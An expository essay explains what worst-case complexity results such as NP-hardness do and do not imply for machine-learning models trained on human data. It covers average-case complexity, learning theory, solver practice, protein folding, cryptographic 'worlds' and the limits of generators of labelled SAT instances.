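# Worst-case complexity and models trained on human work

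## What a hardness result claims and what training aims at

Computational complexity theory studies how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that need grows as the input gets longer. In machine learning, people fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Both fields address tasks such as planning delivery routes, scheduling a factory or finding a proof. For many such tasks nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, and people now give them to language models and other systems trained on records of human work. Some writers conclude that the systems must fail. Others might see them succeed and conclude that they have overcome a long-standing limit. Whether either conclusion holds depends on what a hardness proof covers and what training optimises.

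### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with a blank in it, and an instance is the question with the blank filled in. In 3-SAT, the standard example, each instance is a logical formula made of variables, which can be true or false, and clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. For the clauses (A or B or not C), (not A or C or D) and (not B or not C or not D), the answer is yes, because setting A and C true and B false satisfies all three, whatever D is.

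Four variables allow 16 assignments, few enough to try by hand. Each additional variable doubles that number. A machine that tries a billion assignments a second would take about 37 years to try them all for 60 variables, and about 37,000 years for 70.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as the formal stand-in for "fast". In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson notes that the schoolbook method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the running time of the best known method for factoring an n-digit number into primes grows far faster than any fixed power of n. He grants that the dividing line can mislead, since an exponential 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be far fewer than a polynomial n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such cases have proved rare enough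 that theorists accept them.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time given a short piece of evidence, called a certificate. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial" as people often suppose.) For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which can be checked in a single pass through the clauses even though finding it may take a very long time.

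A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard and also lies in NP, so it is NP-complete. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a problem already known to be hard into it. Kun illustrates this in a blog post with the video game Super Mario. For any given formula, one can build a level that the player can finish exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a program that solved every possible level would also solve every formula. Kun calls these levels "contrived, convoluted, and contorted". Real levels look nothing like them, and ordinary algorithms can play the real ones. NP-hardness is a worst-case claim, meaning that it concerns a method's performance on every instance of a given size, including the hardest.

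P versus NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) appeared. Nearly all complexity theorists work on the assumption that P and NP differ. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is now in doubt. It holds that 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its models had disproved it, and according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) independent researchers were examining the claim. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, a blog post that relays an explanation by the language model Claude and so is weak evidence on its own, adds that the new method would still be slow on large formulas and would leave P versus NP open. Claude has also produced a claimed proof about an algebraic relative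 of P versus NP. The proof passed a computer check, but according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* no human mathematician had checked it, and it also leaves P versus NP open. It is therefore safe to say only that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works on every 3-SAT formula.

Even a proof that no such method exists would only concern how running time grows as n increases without end. It would imply nothing about any single formula, because one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer instantly, even if nobody can tell which. It would also imply nothing about a fixed size, because a table of all formulas with up to 60 variables and their answers would turn the problem into a lookup. Aaronson uses a similar table to argue that a machine could in principle pass any conversation test of limited length, although the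 table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit inside the observed universe.

The size of an instance is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, Wayne ran Glucose, a program for solving satisfiability problems, on three formulas. It solved a Sudoku with 729 variables in a tenth of a second and a car-production scheduling problem with 48,491 variables in 25 seconds. After a night, it still had not solved a formula with only 1,019 variables, which Wayne took to be a disguised factoring problem. Only 4 of the 55 solvers in a public competition had solved that formula in under two hours.

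### Hard somewhere and hard often

An average-case claim concerns instances drawn at random from a stated distribution D. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) study the problem and D as a pair, because the same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. They explain that if a problem is intractable in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes over inputs of all lengths, whereas if it is intractable on average, every efficient algorithm errs on a noticeable share of instances drawn from D.

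An algorithm that gives one wrong answer at each input length makes infinitely many mistakes, so it fails the worst-case standard. But it is wrong on only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the 100-bit inputs, so testing it on random inputs of that length would almost certainly never reveal a mistake.

Expected running time is a poor measure of "fast on average" because one rare input can dominate it. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the exception adds one step to the average. On a machine that needs the square of the number of steps, the exception takes 2²ⁿ steps and the average becomes exponential, although the method is still fast on every other input. Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids this problem. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan give, there must be a constant c > 0 such that the probability that the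 method takes more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ. This allows very slow inputs if they are correspondingly rare. Other definitions require the method to finish quickly on every input but let it answer a few wrongly, which is closer to how a trained model behaves.

It is an open question whether worst-case hardness in NP (P ≠ NP) implies that some NP problem is hard on average under a distribution that a fast program can sample from. Bogdanov and Trevisan review results that rule out some natural ways of proving that it does. Even random 3-SAT, which researchers believe is hard at certain ratios of clauses to variables, has not been proved hard.

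### What training minimises

A model trained on human work starts from pairs: an input x, such as a question or the opening of a text, and an answer y that some person gave. The data distribution D consists of the probabilities with which such pairs occur in the source. The model has adjustable numbers, its weights, written θ, and for each x it assigns a probability p_θ(y | x) to every possible answer. Training looks for weights that make the expected loss small:

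L(θ) = E[ −log₂ p_θ(y | x) ], with the pair (x, y) drawn from D.

The loss on one pair is zero if the model gave the recorded answer probability 1, one bit if it gave it probability 1/2, and about ten bits if it gave it probability 1/1000. Nobody can compute the expected loss over D itself, so training uses the average over the available examples. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) writes the expected loss for whole strings as H(D) + KL(D‖μ), where μ is the model's distribution. H(D) is the entropy of the data, a measure of their unpredictability that doesn't depend on the model's weights. Training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly μ fits D.

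The expected loss weights each input by its probability. An input that appears once in a billion draws, with a loss of 30 bits, adds 0.00000003 bits to the expected loss. An input with probability zero adds nothing, however the model answers it. The loss measures only how well the model predicts what people wrote, so where people usually wrote the wrong answer, the loss is lowest for a model that usually gives that answer too.

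Good results on the training examples would be worth little if they did not carry over to new ones. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, from 1984, supplies conditions under which they do. Let f be the function that gives the right yes-or-no answer to each input, and let H be a finite set of candidate functions that includes f. Training inputs and future inputs come independently from the same distribution D. Suppose the learner finds some candidate h in H that agrees with f on all of

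m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, h errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh draws from D.

Aaronson proves this in a few lines with a counting argument. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of D has a chance below (1 − ε)ᵐ of agreeing with f on all m examples. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with f on all m examples is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most δ when m is chosen by the formula.

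If each candidate is a program of one million bits, |H| is 2 to the power of a million. For an error rate ε of 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of an unrepresentative sample, m is about 69 million examples. Halving ε doubles m. If ε must be 0, no finite number of examples is enough.

Language models do not meet these conditions exactly. People copy and reply to each other's documents on the web, so the documents are not independent draws, and no model fits all its training data perfectly. More elaborate theorems relax some of the conditions, but they typically still conclude that, with high probability, the error is small on inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples.

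The worst-case standard and the statistical one can now stand next to each other:

| Standard | What it requires of a model h |
|---|---|
| Worst case | h(x) = f(x) for every x, at every input length |
| Generalisation | h(x) = f(x) for all but a fraction ε of draws of x from D |

Suppose that inputs are strings of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Let D give equal probability to 2⁵⁰ of these strings and none to the rest. A model that is right on all 2⁵⁰ has an expected error of zero, and no test on data from D will reveal an error. But those strings are only about one in 10¹⁵ of the possible inputs, and the expected error doesn't measure how the model does on the rest. Even so, 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which is more than the hundreds of trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) that current frontier models train on, by Fortnow's account.

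The model may also be right on the remaining strings, and it will be if training has led it to a general rule. But evidence for that must come from something other than its error on D, such as inspecting the rule or testing the model on inputs from another source.

### Two inferences

The argument from hardness to failure is that a model cannot solve a problem because the problem is NP-hard. A LessWrong post, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, argues that, unless P = NP, optimal solutions to NP-hard tasks "will always be computationally intensive" because of the mathematics, not poor engineering. The post also acknowledges that a good-enough answer is often quick to find, and in the comments its author falls back on the weaker claim that complexity is "a soft limit in some circumstances". In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern rejects the broader argument that complexity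 will keep AI weak, saying that it depends on many questionable premises and neglects extra hardware, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time method for it errs on some inputs. To conclude that the method will fail at a job, one must also show that the job supplies those inputs or requires an exact optimum rather than a near-optimal solution. This is sometimes true, but a hardness proof provides no evidence for it.

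A model's success at a task does not show that it has solved the underlying hard problem. Fortnow comes close to this inference but does not endorse it. He observes that machine learning is delivering many of the benefits people expected from P = NP while cryptography remains secure, a combination he calls "Optiland". The security of cryptography matters here because a practical method for all NP problems would break the codes in common use. Wayne gives an example of how success and hardness can coexist. If a program solved 99.99% of satisfiability problems instantly and took exponential time on the rest, the problem would still be NP-complete, and most users would never notice the slow cases.

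Both inferences treat separate questions as one. How hard the inputs are depends on D, which a worst-case proof leaves out. The data, as records of human work, contain the instances that people attempted and the answers they managed to reach. Aaronson stresses that, by all experience, the problems theorists call intractable are at least as hard for humans as for computers.

Even if the inputs are easy and the records are perfect, training may fail to find a good model. Valiant's theorem applies once the learner has a candidate that fits the examples, and finding that candidate can take a lot of computation. Aaronson reports that for some natural learning tasks, a fast way to find one would also break widely used cryptosystems such as RSA.

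A frontier network has about a hundred layers, so one pass through it is a short calculation, but Fortnow argues that a model that writes out intermediate steps, or writes and runs code, can carry out any polynomial-time computation. He also treats the weights as what theorists call advice, which is stored information that a program may consult and that is fixed for each input length. Preparing this advice takes months of training, and the model then answers in seconds or minutes. Advice affects how to interpret hardness results, because some problems that no single polynomial-time program solves at all input lengths have a small circuit for each length. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not, by itself, rule out a set of weights that solves every 3-SAT formula short enough to fit in a given model's input.

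## How hard the instances people meet are

The argument on LessWrong that hardness will limit any AI uses ordinary chores as examples. Packing a suitcase under an airline's weight limit is a case of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Planning a round of errands is a case of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of places. Exam timetabling is a case of graph colouring, because two courses that share a student need different time slots. All three problems are NP-hard. According to the post, extra thinking time cannot keep up with exponential growth, and users should expect even a very intelligent system to miss the best answer on many everyday tasks.

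The classification is correct, but some of the post's examples are too small for exponential growth to matter. Eight errands in an afternoon, for example, can be done in 40,320 different orders, and a laptop can compare them all in well under a second.

Packing the suitcase is no harder. Suppose a traveller has 30 items, a limit of 23 kilograms and a scale that reads to the gram. Instead of checking all of the about one billion possible selections, a program can fill in a table. For each weight up to 23,000 grams, the table gives the greatest total value achievable with the first item, with the first two items, and so on. It has 30 × 23,000 = 690,000 entries. Knapsack is NP-hard because its weights, unlike those of luggage, may have hundreds of digits, which would make the table exponentially long compared with the input.

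A university's exam timetable is a much larger instance, and its difficulty depends largely on how many slots the registrar has. If no course clashes with more than d others, d + 1 slots are always enough, because the registrar can take the courses in any order and put each in a slot that none of its clashing courses occupies. A registrar with far fewer slots has no such guarantee and may face a hard instance.

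Gwern's essay replies to a more ambitious argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who used complexity to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence. In Gwern's reconstruction, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder, and such tasks can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger sizes than its rivals, which earns it only slightly larger rewards, with only small effects in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but calls every premise questionable or false.

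Gwern disputes the premise that most tasks are hard, pointing out that people can settle for a near-optimal answer, use a method specialised for one kind of input, or change the task, as a warehouse does when it paints lines on the floor for its robots. He also disputes the premise that the rewards are small by comparing the chess engine Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their rating difference implies that Komodo would score about 94% in a single game and about 99.8% in a five-game match.

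Gwern suggests that better code and hardware let an agent handle inputs several times larger, but this is doubtful when running time grows steeply. If running time is 2ⁿ, a millionfold speed-up adds only 20 variables, whereas at 1.1ⁿ it adds about 145. The chess example works because chess is a contest, and many tasks are not. The case against the complexity argument therefore depends mostly on the empirical claim that the instances people meet are easier than the worst ones. Although they take opposite sides, Gwern and the LessWrong author agree that complexity shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

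### Why instances differ

Some restrictions on the input remove the hardness altogether. If every clause of a formula joins two variables instead of three, the problem is 2-SAT, and a fast method solves every instance. The clause (A or B) means that if A is false, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be true. A program can write out all such implications and follow the chains they form. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain leads from the variable being true to it being false and another leads back. With three variables in a clause, making one false still leaves a choice between the other two, so the chains branch.

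Everyday tasks have restrictions of this kind. Graph colouring is NP-hard in general, but an office that has to find rooms for meetings with fixed times can take the meetings in order of starting time and add a new room only when none of the rooms already used is free. This always uses as few rooms as possible.

In other cases the hardness varies within a single family of instances. A random 3-SAT formula has m clauses over n variables, with the three variables in each clause chosen at random and each negated with probability 1/2. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) uses such formulas to test language models and describes how the difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables, α = m/n. Almost every formula is satisfiable when α is well below 4.267, and almost none is when α is well above it. For large n the change is abrupt. MiniSAT, a standard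 solver, is fast on both sides of this threshold and slowest near it.

A short calculation explains why there is a threshold at all. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight settings of its three variables makes the clause false. The average number of satisfying assignments per formula is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn).

The average number of satisfying assignments falls below 1 when α exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so beyond that ratio nearly all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of satisfying assignments pull the average up. With 100 variables and α = 4.267, the average is about 230,000, although many of the formulas have no satisfying assignments.

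The peak in running time comes from the way solvers search. MiniSAT and its relatives give variables values one at a time, simplify the formula after each choice, and go back when they reach a contradiction. With few clauses, most choices lead to a solution. With very many clauses, contradictions appear after a handful of choices, so the solver can discard large parts of the search. Near the threshold, contradictions are common but appear late, and Hazra and colleagues attribute the peak to a lack of useful rules of thumb there, which forces the solver into something close to exhaustive search. "Easy" describes running times at the sizes people have tried. At any fixed ratio above the threshold, the work this type of solver needs to show that a formula has no solution still grows exponentially with n, though more slowly at higher ratios.

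Formulas from industry and planning are very different from random ones. Gwern quotes figures from a 2012 paper by Rintanen, who translated planning problems into satisfiability problems. One formula, about airport traffic, had 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses, and the solver Lingeling solved it within the time limit. Another, about satellites, had 19.89 million variables, and Rintanen's planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without undoing any choices. That formula had about 20,000 times as many variables as the one in Wayne's example, which had 1,019 and which most solvers failed to solve. A planning formula contains facts such as "an aeroplane is in one place at a time", so fixing one variable settles many others.

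Routing shows the same gap between the proof and practice. According to Gwern, the largest travelling-salesman instance that anyone has solved exactly has 85,900 cities. An exact solution requires a proof that no shorter tour exists. To get one, solvers first relax the rules of the problem until the shortest "tour" is easy to compute. Its length is a lower limit on the length of any real tour. They then tighten the rules until this limit equals the length of a tour they have found.

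These successes come from a biased sample. One commenter on Computational Complexity, a blog that Fortnow co-writes, notes that solvers frequently fail in practice but people rarely publish the failures. Another says that small formulas that defeat every solver are easy to write, but programmers ignore them because industry never produces them. A standard example is a formula stating that eleven pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only ten holes. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but for ordinary solvers the work grows exponentially with the number of holes. Users also learn to avoid encodings that their solver handles badly. Blog comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that "solvable in practice" partly describes how solvers and their users have adapted to each other. No accepted theory predicts which industrial formulas will be easy.

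### Protein folding

Naam used protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty, and it has since become a standard example of AI success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the usual physical picture, this shape has the lowest free energy.

The hardness proofs concern simplified models. In the best-known one, each unit of the chain is either water-repelling (H) or water-loving (P), and the chain lies on a grid without crossing itself. Every pair of H units that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain lowers the energy by one. Deciding whether a given string of Hs and Ps has a fold with at least k such contacts is NP-complete on both square and cubic grids. The proofs work like the one about Super Mario. They use specially built strings whose best folds encode the solutions of another hard problem.

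AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind, instead predicts the three-dimensional coordinates of a protein from its amino-acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had measured. Its accuracy was already close to that of experiments when Computational Complexity (2020) discussed it. But AlphaFold doesn't search for the lowest value of an energy function or prove that its answer is the lowest. Some natural proteins settle in a shape that is not their lowest-energy one, so a protein's actual structure can differ from the correct answer to the energy-minimization problem.

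Natural proteins differ from the instances in hardness proofs mainly because of evolution. A random chain of amino acids usually doesn't settle into one stable shape. Cells depend on proteins that fold reliably, often within seconds, and mutations that ruin the folding tend to die out. If finding a chain's best shape took an exponential search, the molecule wouldn't reach it in time either, and a cell would have little use for it. Natural selection therefore tends to remove the kind of instance that the hardness proofs construct. Evolution also leaves evidence of a protein's shape. Where two distant positions in a chain touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, and comparing related proteins reveals such pairs. A string of Hs and Ps lacks this evidence because it has no related sequences to compare.

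AlphaFold's success is evidence that the shapes of natural proteins can be predicted from the available data, but not that the system could fold an arbitrary string in the grid model. The hardness of folding in that model was never a good reason to expect AlphaFold to fail.

### Instances that people choose because they are hard

The reply that real instances are often easy fails when somebody selects the instances for their difficulty, as cryptographers do. They need a problem that is hard on nearly every instance their key-generating program produces, since an attacker who can break one key in a hundred has broken the system. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this. It describes the worst case for an attacker, but as the online essay *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* explains, the designer needs to know how the code holds up when the attacker is lucky. Public-key cryptography has mostly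 relied on factoring and related problems in number theory, which are not known to be NP-hard but seem to be hard on almost all the instances cryptographers use. The essay quotes the theorist Christos Papadimitriou, who remarked in 1995 that NP-completeness was largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography.

Even factoring is hard only when the numbers come from the right distribution. Half of all whole numbers are divisible by two, so the designers of RSA multiply two large random primes to get numbers without any small factor. Commenters on the blog Computational Complexity point out that a number 1% away from a factor is useless, while a route 1% longer than the shortest is still useful. They add that the locations of Britain's pubs, for which researchers have computed a shortest tour, weren't chosen to make the problem hard, as RSA's numbers are.

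The basic tool is a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all inputs. Its user picks a random x, computes y = f(x) and publishes y. Anyone else then faces a hard problem whose answer the user already knows.

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorts the open possibilities into five worlds, any of which might be ours. He illustrates them with a fictional Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by giving him a problem he cannot solve and then showing the class the answer.

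| World | Problems in NP | Grouse and codes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Fast methods solve every instance | Grouse always fails; attackers can break every public code |
| Heuristica | Some instances are hard, but finding them is itself hard | Grouse may need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day; codes are no safer |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not with their solutions | Grouse can stump Gauss but has no answer to present; the hardness is useless for codes |
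| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, so one can generate hard instances with known solutions | Grouse wins; people who already share a secret can talk privately |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret over a public channel | Grouse and a favourite pupil can openly agree on a problem that only they can solve |

Pessiland has hard problems but no cryptography, because problems generated together with their solutions are easy to solve there. A program that generates such a pair turns random bits into a problem. Without one-way functions, an attacker can run the program backwards, recover random bits that lead to the same problem, and read off the solution. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but he warned that belief in it rested on two decades of failure to find fast methods for a few problems, during which the methods had improved a great deal.

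Heuristica is a hypothetical world in which P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average under every distribution that a fast program can sample from. The usual defence of AI against hardness results would hold in full there. Impagliazzo points out that even in Heuristica, the time to solve a problem may depend on the time it took to think it up. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that thinking up each new problem requires solving the previous one. The total time then triples with every problem, and after 20 problems it has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

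His other example is chip design. A method that checks most circuits correctly may still fail on the smallest circuits that do a given job, which are the ones an engineer cares about. These circuits come from a long search, so they need not resemble typical ones. The same could be true of any task whose inputs come from earlier optimisation.

### Optiland

Fortnow uses the name Optiland for the present mix of powerful machine learning and secure codes, which combines features of two of these worlds. The 2020 post lists its benefits, including face recognition, translation, protein structures and a shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs. Fortnow still described the present this way in June 2026, in *Respect the P v NP Problem* on Computational Complexity.

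In the post on which the solver users commented, Fortnow rejects the idea that we live in Heuristica and Cryptomania at once. Cryptography needs some NP problem to be hard on average, and Heuristica by definition has none. But solvers can work well in practice while cryptography remains secure if the two involve different distributions of instances. For example, one can translate the factoring of an RSA number into a satisfiability formula. If factoring such numbers is hard, satisfiability is hard on average over those formulas, but it can still be easy on the formulas that planners and chip designers produce.

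This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the planners' formulas are easy. Fortnow suggests theory may need a new world, which he tentatively calls "Practica", for problems people can solve in practice though not on average in the formal sense. Researchers who build solvers told him that the hard problems are the ones people designed to be hard. He writes that he doesn't know how to turn this into mathematics, or even what the right questions are. So Optiland describes what has happened so far, but it can't be used to predict whether a new task will behave like route planning or like factoring.

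### From the worst case to the average

A proof that worst-case hardness in NP always implies average-case hardness would rule out Heuristica. A proof of P ≠ NP would then also show that hard instances are easy to generate. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes where the question stood in October 2026.

Complexity theorists also study the polynomial hierarchy, a larger class than NP that includes questions with alternating conditions, such as "Is there a circuit of this size that gives the right output for every input?" Settling whether easiness on average implies easiness on every input for this class is a necessary step towards settling it for NP. In the main advance, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it has a method that takes at most 2^(O(n/log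 n)) steps on every input. This is better than 2ⁿ, but still far from polynomial. For n = 1,000, n/log₂ n is about 100, so the bound is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps even if the hidden constant is 1.

Goldberg and colleagues show that closing the rest of the gap is equivalent to answering a question about compressing strings. One task is to distinguish strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that no program of nearly that length can print, even with a time limit polynomial in t. This task is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average. A second task requires a finer distinction, because the larger time limit is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string. That task is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore means showing that a fast method for the first task would yield one for the second.

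Goldberg and colleagues also prove that many familiar techniques cannot show this. Most basic arguments in complexity theory "relativise", meaning they remain valid if every program gets access to some fixed source of answers. The paper constructs a source with which the cruder task is easy and the finer one hard, so no argument that relativises can connect the two, though other kinds of proof might.

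### The universal distribution

For one distribution, average-case and worst-case difficulty do coincide, and its discoverers thought that real data might resemble it. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The universal distribution gives x a probability of

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)),

up to a correction that makes the probabilities sum to one. Strings with short descriptions, such as a million zeros, get high probability, while strings that look random get very little.

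Li and Vitanyi (1992) prove the claim in their title, *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, for any algorithm that always halts. Their proof relies on the property that gives the universal distribution, m, its name. If a program can approximate the probabilities of a distribution P from below, then there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c × m(x) for every x.

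Let T(n) be the longest running time of an algorithm A on inputs of length n, and let xₙ be the first input, in alphabetical order, on which A takes that long. Let P be the distribution that, for each n, gives xₙ all the probability that the universal distribution m spreads over the strings of length n. A program can approximate P, so m must give xₙ at least a fraction 1/c of the total for its length, where c doesn't depend on n. The average running time under m on inputs of length n is then at least T(n)/c. Computational Complexity (2004) explains less formally that a small set of worst inputs has a short description, and that the universal distribution gives more probability to whatever has a short description.

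Li and Vitanyi illustrate this with the sorting method Quicksort. On random lists of n items it takes about n log n steps on average, but the basic version takes about n² steps on lists already sorted. Sorted lists are simple, so they have high probability under m, and the average time under m is also of order n². The theorem also implies that, unless P = NP, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average under m.

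Li and Vitanyi conclude from this that worst-case complexity has considerable practical importance, because real inputs often come from simple processes and so have probabilities close to m(x). This is reasonable for Quicksort, since sorted lists are common, but it doesn't follow for natural data in general. The inequality P(x) ≤ c × m(x) implies that an algorithm that is fast on average under m is also fast under P, up to the constant. But an algorithm can be slow under m and fast under P if P never produces the slow inputs. Li and Vitanyi do show that P(x) and m(x) are usually close for strings drawn from P, but the strings that make the average under m large may be ones that P almost never produces.

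The constant is a further obstacle because it is roughly 2 to the power of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies P. If describing A and the search for its slowest inputs takes 1,000 bits, the guaranteed lower bound on the average is only about T(n)/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even with T(n) = 2ⁿ, this gives no useful bound for inputs shorter than 1,000 bits.

It is also unclear how the world would produce such inputs. The obvious way to find xₙ is to run A on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the universal distribution may not be sampleable, so they turn to distributions that a fast program can sample from. Fortnow's account restricts trained models further, to distributions whose probabilities a fast program can calculate.

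The slowest inputs of a simple algorithm are also simple, in the sense that they have short descriptions. The theorem therefore undermines one common explanation of why practical problems are easy, which is that real data are simple. Planning formulas must be easy for a more specific reason.

One candidate is the time it takes to get from the description to the string. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, replace K(x) with Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The difference Kᵗ(x) − K(x) is the computational depth of x. A million zeros have almost no depth, because a short program prints them quickly. A random string has almost none either, because no short program prints it at any speed. The string xₙ may be very deep. Under an unproved assumption, Antunes and Fortnow show that a problem is easy on average under every sampleable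 distribution exactly when some method solves each input x in a time of at most

2^(O(depth of x + log |x|)),

where |x| is the length of x and the depth is measured with a polynomial time limit. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a later version, based on randomised programs, that needs no such assumption.

If a problem is easy on average under every sampleable distribution, only deep inputs can be slow to solve, and depth comes from long computation. A list of delivery addresses is unlikely to be deep, but a circuit that engineers have spent months minimising might be. The result doesn't cover other problems, which may be slow even on shallow inputs. For example, the product of two random primes is shallow, since a fast program can make it from random bits, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor it.

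## What a record of human work contains

People may meet hard instances of a problem, but a model learns only from those that reach its training data with an answer. Correct answers to a hard problem are hard to find. A program can print millions of random 3-SAT formulas, but somebody must then find out which of them have a satisfying assignment. It is easier to choose the answer first and write the question around it. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that, under a common assumption, no fast generator of correctly labelled examples can cover an NP-hard problem completely.

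### Formulas written around their answers

*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) describes a generator that works backwards in this way. To make a satisfiable formula, it first picks a random assignment, for example A and C true, B and D false. For each clause, it picks some variables and decides how many terms should be true under that assignment, with at least one true. It then places the negations to match. For example, A, B and D with one true term can give (A or B or D), and B, C and D with two can give (not B or C or D). The chosen assignment makes every clause true, so the label "yes" is certain without anyone having to solve the formula.

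An unsatisfiable formula has no such assignment to start from, so the generator plants a contradiction instead. If most clauses have three variables, it picks three variables and writes all eight clauses that can be made by negating none, some or all of them. Every setting of the three variables makes one of these clauses false. The generator then adds other clauses as filler, which cannot make the formula satisfiable.

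Gal and colleagues timed how long it takes to make one formula of each kind near the threshold where random formulas stop being satisfiable. With 250 variables, their generator took about 9 milliseconds, while drawing random formulas and labelling them with the solver CaDiCaL took about 4 seconds. With 1,000 variables, the generator took 39 milliseconds, while the solver would take more than 300,000 years, by extrapolation from smaller sizes.

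The planted contradiction is easy to find, however. A program could answer "no" if it finds eight different clauses on the same three variables and "yes" otherwise. It would run quickly on formulas of any size and be right on every formula with three-variable clauses that this method produces. But random unsatisfiable formulas near the threshold almost never contain such a compact contradiction, so the program would wrongly answer "yes" to nearly all of them. Gal and colleagues use their formulas to supplement solver-labelled ones and report that the mixture improves predictions.

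Satisfiable formulas made this way have subtler biases. The simplest version of the method draws each clause at random from those that the hidden assignment makes true. A formula with a thousand satisfying assignments is then a thousand times as likely to appear as a formula of the same size with one, because any of the thousand could have been the hidden assignment. Each term is also true under the hidden assignment four times out of seven, so counting how often a variable appears with and without a negation gives clues to its value. Gal and colleagues try to reduce such differences by copying statistics from the formulas they want to predict, including the number of true terms per clause.

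### Why a fast generator leaves instances out

A more sophisticated generator could make its contradictions harder to find, but the theorem of Yehuda and colleagues would still apply. The theorem covers any polynomial-time program that uses random bits and prints an instance with its correct yes-or-no label.

The theorem assumes that NP ≠ coNP. The class coNP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. For 3-SAT, nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists believe there is none. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because if P were equal to NP, one could check a "no" by solving the instance.

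The proof uses the generator's random bits as the certificate. Suppose that, with random bits r, the generator prints a formula x and the label "no". Anyone can run the generator again with the same r and check that it prints x and "no" again. Since the generator never mislabels a formula, this proves that x is unsatisfiable. The rerun takes polynomial time, and r is short because a polynomial-time program can read only polynomially many bits.

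If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula from some choice of bits, however unlikely, those bits would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, and 3-SAT would lie in coNP. Since every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT, NP and coNP would then be equal. If they are not equal, the generator must miss some unsatisfiable formulas. By contrast, the simple generator that starts from an assignment can produce every satisfiable formula.

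The argument also rules out a fast program that translates each missing formula into one that the generator does reach and that has the same answer. If such a program existed, the random bits behind the translated formula would certify the original's answer. The formulas within the generator's reach form a sub-problem that is no longer NP-hard, because both its "yes" and its "no" answers have short certificates.

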